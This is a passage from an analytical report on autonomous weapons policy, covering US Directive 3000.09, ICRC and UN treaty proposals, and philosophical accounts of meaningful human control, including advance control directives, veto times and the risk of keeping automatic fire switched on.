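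Some weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before deployment. The department's top policy official and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times. The head of research and engineering must also agree before development, and the head of acquisition before deployment. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review for an "urgent military need", but a recent law requires the department to tell Congress about any waiver.

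Supervised autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review if they protect crewed bases, ships, aircraft or vehicles from time-critical attacks or from saturation attacks, which are large enough to overwhelm the defence. These weapons may select objects as targets but not people. The Phalanx fits this description well.

The rules therefore allow lighter review when operators have little time to act. A supervised weapon that searches for parked tanks needs senior approval even if its operator has ten minutes to stop each attack, while one that defends a ship from missiles is exempt even if its operator has three seconds. To qualify, a weapon must also be supervised, defensive and aimed at objects. Space-based interceptors for Golden Dome would probably not qualify, since they would defend a whole country rather than one base or vessel.

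The exemption has good reasons behind it: such weapons have a narrow job, navies have decades of experience with them, and a crew that waits for a person's approval may die. The weapons must still meet the directive's general standard and pass ordinary testing and legal review. But Patriot, which was responsible for the mistaken shootdowns of 2003, is also a defensive system built to stop fast attacks. Limiting it to targeting objects did not protect the people inside the aircraft. This suggests that the long record of defensive weapons is a reason to keep examining them closely, though it does not prove that they are more dangerous than other autonomous weapons, which armed forces have used far less.

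The directive does not seem to have changed in 2026. In March the Congressional Research Service dated the latest version to January 2023. In July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) was still calling for an update. The department must notify Congress within 30 days of any change.

US policy does not ban autonomous weapons that operate without supervision. Officials have said the country may have to develop them if its competitors do. The same reasoning could lead two rivals to drop human review.

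### What the Red Cross wants

Since 2021, the ICRC has called for a binding treaty that would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon. The first is any weapon whose effects its user cannot understand, predict and explain, which would probably include many weapons that continue to learn after activation. The second is any weapon that targets people directly.

The case for the second ban depends partly on how quickly a person's legal status can change. A soldier who is wounded or surrenders becomes protected within seconds. A sensor may have trouble telling a soldier who is laying down a rifle and raising both hands from one who is preparing to shoot. A human can also misread these movements but can use context to interpret them, while the machine has only a general profile of a target. Armed forces would lose little by accepting this ban now, because they generally use autonomous weapons against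 objects. That could change quickly as more of them acquire drones that find their own targets.

For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC proposes five kinds of limit:

- **Targets:** only military objectives by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships.
- **Duration and area:** a limited operating time and a limited space.
- **Scale:** a limited number of engagements.
- **Situation:** no civilians or civilian objects present.
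- **Supervision:** as far as feasible, a person who can supervise effectively, intervene in time and switch the weapon off.

If supervision is not feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or disable itself.

The ICRC's limits on autonomous weapons also apply to defensive systems. It counts ships' close-in guns, and the systems that protect vehicles from incoming rockets, as autonomous weapons when they select and attack targets by themselves. But armed forces already use these systems largely as the limits require, against projectiles, usually away from civilians, and with a person watching. A gun defending a warship on the open sea could meet the limits fairly easily. The same gun might not meet them when protecting a base in a city, because civilians would be nearby, although those civilians might be safer with it.

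The proposal excludes decision-support systems because a person formally chooses the target. A treaty like this would therefore not have restricted the use of Maven in Iran, where staff may have had far less time to think than the law assumes. The duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions still apply to attacks that use these systems.

### What governments negotiated

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts, the GGE on LAWS, has been drafting elements of a possible agreement. Its *Rolling text* (December 2025) calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that a weapon's use and effects comply with the law.

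States should provide this control partly by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. They should also keep the weapon within a defined perimeter, use it only against military objects and prevent it from significantly changing its mission without human intervention. The draft gives no figures for these limits, so a state could set them very loosely.

The draft's wording on stopping a weapon is weaker still. Under the draft, states should ensure that people can deactivate a weapon "in a timely manner and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself. The "or" means a weapon could meet this provision with a self-destruct timer even if no person could stop it. The ICRC accepts such a mechanism only where human intervention is not feasible, a condition the draft lacks.

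The December draft does not explicitly exempt defensive systems, but it leaves open whether certain kinds of system might be excluded. The experts adopted a different definition in their final report on 4 September 2026. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), also by Sari, the new definition covers combinations of weapons and technology "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target in a way that causes death, without operator intervention. A Phalanx would probably meet it even in manual mode, since it is capable of automatic fire and could hit a crewed aircraft.

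The new definition may also cover much more than the weapon. Earlier drafts required the parts to be "functionally integrated", but the final version only requires them to be "operating together". Sari warns that this wording might include distant sensors that supply a weapon with targets. If so, controlling the weapon could involve several people in different places, none of whom sees the whole attack.

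The ICRC had lobbied for stronger limits before the final session. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomed the draft report's provisions on human control, testing and predictability, but objected that the draft did not ban targeting people and had dropped an earlier restriction to military objectives by nature. The ICRC still considered the draft a sufficient basis for a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) took a similar view of the adopted report, though it said the text did not reflect all the progress made. More than 70 states supported using the group's work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

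### The Geneva decision

On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons and gave themselves until 2028. They did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they committed only to "elaborate" a possible accord. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin that year.

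Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed such negotiations before the meeting. Activists said most countries supported work toward a treaty, but any of the convention's 128 parties can block a proposal because decisions require consensus. Advocacy groups mainly blamed Russia, which has resisted binding rules. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

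China's approach to a ban is narrower. In a 2022 working paper for the experts, it described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as those that combine several features, one of which is that nobody can stop them once they have started. A weapon with a working stop button would fall outside that category, even if its supervisor had almost no time to press it.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the Geneva decision a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could view it positively or negatively. The decision sets governments a deadline and gives them the experts' work to build on, but it does not yet require any armed force to change how its operators work.

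### What Trump and Xi agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed human control of AI when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. Without a text, nobody can tell whether "involved" means approving each attack, monitoring the weapon or only activating it.

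An earlier commitment was narrower and clearer because it identified the decision that humans should control. In November 2024, the White House recorded that Xi and President Biden had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement did not specify how much time or information such control requires either.

### Would a three-second veto be enough?

If a gun selects a target and fires three seconds later unless its supervisor stops it, the supervisor is on the loop and has time to press the button. But the supervisor may not have time to understand the situation, since drivers need at least about three seconds to begin to understand the road ahead. Whether the arrangement is acceptable depends heavily on the target. The table compares a missile approaching a warship on the open sea with a civilian truck that an army has borrowed and is driving near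 a town.

| Rule or proposal | Missile at sea | Borrowed truck near a town |
|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Probably enough, if the crew took feasible precautions | Probably not, if a slower attack was feasible |
| Directive 3000.09 | Probably enough, without senior review | Uncertain, and the weapon would normally need senior review |
| ICRC proposal | Probably enough, within strict limits | Not enough |
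| UN draft of December 2025 | Probably enough, within limits | Doubtful, unless its users could predict and limit the harm |
| US and Chinese statements | Too vague to tell | Too vague to tell |

A government's lawyers might disagree with some of these interpretations. The truck fails the ICRC's test because it is not a military objective by nature and because civilians are nearby. Neither reason depends on the veto, so giving the supervisor a minute instead of three seconds would not change the result.

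In the missile case, the three seconds for a veto also add little to the crew's justification for the attack, which is mainly that they expected missiles, checked for civilian aircraft and restricted what the gun could fire at. Under the US directive, the operator of a supervised weapon must be able to stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A three-second veto might prevent a second mistaken shot, but if the first destroys an airliner, the damage is already unacceptable.

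The drafters could have set a minimum time, such as the five seconds Jacqueline Viteznik proposed, but a single figure would be hard to choose. Five seconds may be plenty for a missile the crew has tracked for a minute and far too little for a truck.

Weapons law does set exact limits on other things. A 1907 convention required drifting naval mines to become harmless within an hour of leaving their user's control. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions exempts certain weapons only if, among other conditions, they contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions. Both limits apply to the weapon, which an inspector can examine. A minimum time for human judgment would be much harder to enforce, because an inspector would need records of what the operator saw and when, and armed forces rarely share those.

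## Control set in advance: whether it counts as meaningful human control

When a weapon acts too fast for anyone to judge each shot, people can still decide beforehand what it may do. A warship's crew can set its gun to fire only at objects that fly fast and straight at the ship, switch the gun on when they expect an attack, and switch it off before a friendly helicopter returns. They can make these choices without a missile in view. People disagree about whether a judgment about a whole class of future attacks can replace a judgment about each one.

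### What people can decide beforehand

*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes three kinds of control that experts now widely regard as practical limits on these weapons: control over the weapon's settings, over the environment in which it operates, and over how people interact with it during use. People can fix most of the settings, and much of the environment, before the weapon acts. They can limit its targets, area and duration, as the ICRC proposes, choose its mode, and decide which tests it must pass before anyone relies on it. They can also set conditions that make it stop by itself, such as a lost radio link or a certain number of shots.

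A limit controls a machine only if something enforces it, and nothing enforced Knight Capital's $2 million limit. Limits can also loosen over time. The ICRC (2026) warns of a recent trend toward relaxing the restrictions on where and against what armed forces may use autonomous weapons.

SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, and the ICRC studied what human control requires in practice. Their joint report (SIPRI 2020) called for a combination of controls, according to Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*. That article argues that earlier decisions "cannot substitute" for control during use and that some weapons may therefore have to operate at human speed.

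### Moving decisions out of the heat of the moment

The best evidence for deciding earlier comes from wars in which people fired the weapons themselves. CNA (2018), a US research centre that analyses military operations, found that mistaken identity accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. In May 2011, soldiers at a mountain outpost saw four figures digging on a nearby ridge, one apparently carrying a weapon. The outpost had come under attack every day for a week, so the soldiers fired in self-defence. They had fired on girls cutting grass with sickles, killing one and wounding four.

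More time did not always help. In February 2010, a drone crew in Uruzgan province watched a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours. Image analysts told the crew that children were present, but this information never reached the troops on the ground, who believed the vehicles were about to attack them. Helicopters fired on the vehicles, causing 23 civilian casualties.

From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan changed how it planned operations. Staff studied normal civilian activity in an area, and commanders placed snipers beforehand so that troops would be less likely to need artillery or bombs. CNA reports that civilian casualties fell over time, with no apparent loss of effectiveness and no increase in the force's own casualties. It considers a key reason to be that people had fewer decisions to make under the pressure of combat.

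CNA applies the same reasoning to the Patriot battery that killed the US Navy pilot Nathan White in 2003. Planners had chosen where to put the battery but had not set up safe corridors for returning aircraft. An early-warning aircraft was tracking White's jet as friendly, but nobody matched its track with Patriot's. Better decisions at these earlier points might have saved White, even if nobody had reacted faster that night.

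This evidence supports adding earlier controls, but it does not show that they can replace later ones. In Afghanistan, people still made the final decision to fire, with better information. The Uruzgan attack stopped only because the helicopter pilots saw people in brightly coloured clothes, which Afghan women often wore, running from the vehicles. The fall in casualties may also have had other causes, since the fighting changed over those years. CNA suggests introducing autonomous weapons first where civilians are rare or easy to identify, such as under water or in air defence, but notes that air defence still carries a risk of fratricide.

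### Advance control directives

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes putting such early decisions into a formal document modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. An "advance control directive" would state what a machine may do when nobody can follow it closely, either because it acts too fast or because so little happens for so long.

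The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. They would watch a fast system's decisions slowed to a pace they could follow, and a slow system's decisions sped up. They could also introduce sensor errors and communication failures to see how the machine responded. The commander would then adjust the machine's limits and sign the directive. Devitt suggests that more senior commanders should also have to understand it and accept ultimate responsibility for the deployment.

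Devitt lists nine things the directive might contain, including the machine's weaknesses, the conditions it can operate in, the missions it may carry out and how much risk the commander will accept. The directive would also specify who is responsible for each function and what records the machine must keep for later review.

The directive's main advantage is accountability, because it would identify a responsible person and show what that person knew. Devitt compares a commander given only partial information with a patient whose doctor has withheld facts, and argues that neither has made a free choice. By that standard, the Patriot crews of 2003 could not have given informed approval to the automatic mode, because the Army had not taught them its known faults.

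Devitt acknowledges a wealth of evidence that advance care directives, the medical precedent for setting control in advance, have little connection with the outcomes that matter, partly because illnesses change quickly and patients cannot foresee every situation. War is probably harder to plan for, since the enemy tries to create situations that nobody foresaw. In one of Devitt's examples, a sensor identifies an enemy truck with 95% confidence, but the enemy has put out cardboard cut-outs of wheels to fool it.

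Devitt replies that a machine, unlike a patient, will not change its mind, and that people can restrict it to a few functions. Both make the machine more likely to follow the directive, but the directive may still be wrong for the situation. Devitt also mentions the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led British forces to disaster. A machine that cannot depart from its directive will keep following a bad plan that soldiers could abandon.

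### How long automatic fire should stay on

A simple calculation shows how much a time limit can achieve. Suppose a ship's software wrongly marks one harmless track in 10,000 as a threat, sees 500 harmless tracks an hour and fires at everything it marks. If the errors are independent, then:

chance of at least one false engagement = 1 − (1 − p)^(r × t)

Here p is the error rate, r is the number of tracks per hour and t is the number of hours.

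| Automatic fire allowed for | Harmless tracks | Chance of at least one false engagement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 83 | 0.8% |
| 1 hour | 500 | 4.9% |
| 6 hours | 3,000 | 26% |
| 24 hours | 12,000 | 70% |

Cutting the time the gun is on from six hours to ten minutes reduces the risk as much as making the software 36 times more accurate. But 36 separate ten-minute periods together carry the same 26% risk as six continuous hours. A time limit therefore helps only if the crew has enough warning of attacks to leave the gun off for most of the day.

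The crew must also weigh this risk against the danger of leaving the gun off. On average, six hours in automatic mode produce 0.3 false engagements. If each one destroyed a jet with two people aboard, the expected loss would be 0.6 lives. If there were a 2% chance of an attack that only automatic fire could stop, and the attack would otherwise kill 37 people, as the one on the USS Stark did, the expected loss from leaving the gun off would be 0.74 lives. Leaving it on would then be slightly safer. But if each false engagement destroyed an airliner carrying 290 people, the expected loss from leaving it on would be 87 lives.

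The calculation leaves out correlated errors, which can make a time limit much less useful. Suppose the software makes no errors on 99 days out of 100, but on the other day, interference makes it misjudge one track in 100. Its average error rate is still one in 10,000. On that day, it would mark about 30 harmless tracks in six hours, and even ten minutes of automatic fire would carry a 57% risk. A limit on the number of shots would then protect people better than a limit on time.

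It also leaves out deception and changed conditions. An enemy who learns the software's criteria can try to make harmless objects meet them, which would raise the error rate far above the rate in tests. An error rate measured over open ocean may also greatly underestimate the errors near an airport. Patriot's automatic mode had a similar problem, because its logic came from a system built for much higher altitudes.

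### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that a person can control a machine without being close to its actions in time or space. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

Tracking means the system responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If a commander would hold fire because children were present, the system must detect the children and hold fire too. It must also do this in new situations, so a record of correct results is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It classified its photographs correctly, but it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

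Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible. The usual comparison is with a drunk driver, who may be unable to avoid a crash but is responsible for choosing to drink before driving. Similarly, an officer who understands a gun and switches it on can be responsible for a shot that nobody had time to stop.

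The tracking and tracing conditions allow control set in advance to count, and they also explain how a human in the loop can lack control. Commanders in Iraq wanted the Patriot system to stop enemy missiles, but its criteria also fitted the flight path of a descending British jet. Tracking therefore failed, even though the crew launched the missile. At Knight Capital, people could switch off the router, but tracing failed because nobody understood what the old code would do.

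Roorda argued that commanders keep sufficient control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures, even with no operator present at the moment of attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that planning can contribute to control, but doubt that current practices will be adequate for every future weapon. In 2018 they also thought that machines could not yet track human reasons well enough to attack unsupervised in complex surroundings.

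Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that reasons do not always favour a single action. Two competent captains might reasonably disagree about whether to fire at an ambiguous contact, in which case the software has no single right answer to track. Devitt's directive would partly solve this by recording how much risk a particular captain accepts, but the captain would have to decide this for situations that nobody had yet seen.

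Tracking is also very hard to verify. Engineers can test a weapon in thousands of situations, but the condition covers situations they did not think of too. Tracking is therefore more useful for explaining why a system failed than for certifying that one is safe.

### Different controls for different uses

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), Amoroso and Tamburrini reject the search for one standard that suits every weapon. In their view, human control must serve three purposes: to stop a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians, to ensure that someone can bear criminal responsibility, and to keep decisions about people's lives with a moral agent.

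They propose a set of "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. The "then" part states how much human control it needs, using a slightly modified version of Sharkey's five levels. A person would normally have to choose the target, and states would have to agree on any exceptions:

| Use | Minimum human control |
|---|---|
| Any use without an agreed exception | A person chooses the target, perhaps from a list |
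| A target that planners selected beforehand | A person approves the attack after checking that nothing relevant has changed |
| People or crewed vehicles in a place without civilians, such as the high seas | A person approves the attack |
| Defence against incoming missiles and shells | A person supervises and can veto the attack |

The exception for missile defence narrowed as the proposal developed. *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, an earlier version by Amoroso and Tamburrini, allowed supervision alone for weapons that defend occupied sites or vehicles. The 2021 version allows it only for weapons that defend against objects. A sentry gun that fires at people approaching a base might have qualified under the earlier version but would not under the 2021 one.

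Amoroso and Tamburrini reject the Dutch government's "wider loop" approach, which treats decisions at the planning stage as sufficient control. They accept that it may work for fixed targets that planners have already mapped, but not for targets that appear later. They would allow a weapon to operate without further human involvement only if limits on time and space were so tight that the operator had effectively chosen the target. A salvo of missiles fired at a particular line of tanks could meet this condition, but Britain's Brimstone missile would not meet it if it searched for its own targets inside a "kill box". The original Brimstone did not comply with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had to modify it to let a person select the target with a laser.

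This approach has practical advantages. Governments that rely on Phalanx would have less reason to oppose a treaty that permits it, and Directive 3000.09 already treats such defences more leniently than other autonomous weapons.

The model's weak point is the veto. Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that as weapons become faster, supervision may leave "only the illusion" of meaningful control. Their exception for missile defence relies on this kind of supervision, although most of the safety comes from limits that people set in advance. The model therefore depends more on control set in advance than its five levels suggest.

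### Schwarz's objection

In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, the political theorist Schwarz doubts that people can remain moral agents when they work inside such systems. Schwarz argues that complex technology shapes what its users notice, expect and consider reasonable to do, whereas most debate treats a weapon as a tool that carries out its user's wishes.

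Schwarz describes three limits on human judgment. The first is cognitive, because people working with computers tend to reason quickly and defer to the machine. The second is knowledge. Operators often cannot tell how an AI reached its recommendation, and the AI cannot consider anything that has not been turned into data. The third is time. Phalanx and SeaRAM, a related missile system, complete their task in seconds, and software that predicts threats makes operators feel rushed even when they have time to think. Under these conditions people have little opportunity to hesitate or show mercy, and they may gradually lose the ability to make such judgments.

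Control set in advance answers part of this objection, because an officer can spend an afternoon deciding when a gun may fire, without the pressure of an incoming missile. The rules of an older defensive system are also much easier to understand than the workings of a neural network.

But the officer still works within the system that Schwarz criticises. The manufacturer decides which settings are available, and test results may leave out much of what matters morally. This is a serious problem when the targets are people, because a soldier may surrender after a commander has signed the directive, and showing mercy depends on seeing that particular person. The problem is smaller when the targets are missiles, which cannot surrender, although a mistake can still kill the crew of an aircraft.

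Schwarz accepts that meaningful human control is a useful legal concept because it can preserve some human involvement and counter the idea that full autonomy is inevitable. A shorter version of the argument, the ICRC's *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, warns against confusing the legal concept with the ability to act as a moral agent. On this view, a weapon could meet every legal requirement without anyone having made a real moral judgment about the people it killed.

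### When a human in the loop makes things worse

Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, makes a very different criticism, that requiring human approval can itself cause harm. Whether a person makes a weapon safer is a question of fact. If a ship's defences work better without someone approving each shot, safety cannot be the reason for requiring approval.

Davidovic, a philosopher, also argues that testing can gradually make human approval meaningless. Suppose a program correctly identifies military targets, but test operators hesitate whenever something nearby resembles a school bus. Developers might remove the information that made them hesitate from the display. Operators would then agree with the program more often and the test results would improve, but the operators would be less able to catch the program's mistakes.

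Davidovic's most controversial claim is about choosing targets in advance. An officer might order an attack on a person in enemy uniform who is approaching a base with a rocket launcher, or might draw a box on a map and let a machine attack anyone in it who fits the same description. Davidovic sees no significant moral difference between the two if the information is equally good.

That condition is hard to meet. An officer looking at one person can notice things the description omits, such as raised hands, while the box may cover people nobody has seen. The argument works better for missiles, because a defender can learn most of what they need to know from a few measurements.

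The claim about safety is harder to answer. If a reviewer makes a system less accurate in realistic tests, requiring review could lead to more deaths. But tests can include only the surprises their designers thought of. The helicopter pilots in Uruzgan stopped firing because of a detail nobody had told them to look for, and a test of routine attacks might have shown no benefit from having them there.

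### Slowing the machine down

If people are too slow for the machine, designers can make the machine wait. The most specific recent proposal, from Jacqueline Viteznik of ARI, is a minimum wait of five seconds. Viteznik drew on the studies of drivers and on combat research, which found that delays of about ten seconds in updating positions made targets significantly harder to identify. The proposed minimum is well below that delay. Commanders could require a longer wait when civilians were nearby, or waive the minimum when operationally necessary.

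The main objection is that an enemy who does not wait will gain an advantage. Viteznik acknowledges this, but notes that US forces already operate with delays from slow communications and limited computing power. How much five more seconds would matter depends on the engagement:

| Engagement | Cost of waiting five seconds |
|---|---|
| Bombing a building two hours' flight away | 0.07% of the flight time |
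| Firing a long-range missile at a jet closing at 600 metres per second | 3 kilometres of distance |
| Firing a gun in a close dogfight | Probably the whole opportunity to fire |

The objection is therefore strong for close combat but very weak for most attacks on buildings. It may not apply even to long-range missiles. In the earlier example of an uncrewed jet, the operator had 30 seconds to approve a single shot, so a five-second minimum would have fit within that time.

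A bigger weakness is that a five-second delay may achieve very little. Viteznik concedes that it would not have solved the problem in the Tornado shootdown, where by one account the operator had almost ten seconds. The proposal also requires only that five seconds pass between each recommendation and the attack, not that a person spend them considering it. If eight aircraft recommended attacks at the same moment, all eight could fire five seconds later, and a single pilot would have had about 0.6 seconds to consider each recommendation.

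The exceptions could also cause trouble. The proposal exempts defences against incoming munitions but not attacks on vehicles or other platforms, and a drone that explodes on impact could count as a munition or a platform. Commanders would also be most likely to waive the minimum against a fast enemy, when operators are most prone to error. The minimum would bind only one side, whereas a circuit breaker on an exchange applies to all traders.

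### Three machines, five tests

The elements of control that Article 36 proposed can be turned into tests of decisions made in advance:

- Information: did the people who set the limits know enough about the machine and its surroundings?
- Time: could they think carefully before setting them?
- Power to stop: can someone withdraw the machine's authority before it does serious harm?
- Foreseeability: could they predict what the machine would do, including how it might fail?
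- Accountability: does someone answer for the result who could have prevented it?

The table applies these tests to a ship's gun in automatic mode far from any air route, a trading algorithm with working limits on its orders, and an uncrewed fighter that is permitted to keep attacking aircraft after losing contact with its operator. The US Air Force does not allow such attacks, but commanders might want them if an enemy jammed their communications.

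| Test | Ship's gun | Trading algorithm | Uncrewed fighter without a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Pass, if the crew knows which aircraft are nearby | Pass for the firm's own orders | Fail, because the information soon goes out of date |
| Time | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Power to stop | Weak for the first shot, better for later ones | Pass | Fail, apart from automatic limits |
| Foreseeability | Pass for missiles, doubtful for aircraft with faulty transponders | Pass for the firm's losses, fail for the whole market | Fail against a deceptive enemy |
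| Accountability | Pass, if the captain understands the gun | Pass | Doubtful |

The ship's gun remains under fairly good human control because its crew stays with it. They may be unable to judge each shot, but they can keep checking whether the reasons for switching the gun on still hold. An airliner flying at 250 metres per second takes ten minutes to cover 150 kilometres, so a crew that detects it at that distance has plenty of time to switch the gun off. Control fails if the crew leaves the gun on for hours without checking, or uses it where friendly aircraft may appear without warning.

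The trading algorithm best meets the standard for meaningful human control. A limit on a firm's total position works even if nobody understands why the program is buying, and staff can disconnect it at any time. But Knight Capital's failure showed that time to prepare is not enough by itself, and one firm's limits cannot protect the whole market.

The uncrewed fighter clearly passes only the test of whether people have enough time to decide. Planners might have weeks to write its orders, but after 20 minutes without a communications link, a friendly jet could be 300 kilometres from its last known position. Nobody could update the fighter or call off an attack. If it attacked the friendly jet, the commander who signed its directive could be held responsible, but might have had no way to foresee or prevent the mistake.

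Commanders could set tighter limits by allowing the fighter to attack only cruise missiles, inside a small area and for no more than five minutes after losing contact. They would also have to keep friendly aircraft at least 75 kilometres from that area when the link failed, since a jet could cover that distance in five minutes. These restrictions would make the fighter much more like the ship's gun, but they would also remove most of the freedom that makes an independent fighter attractive when communications fail.
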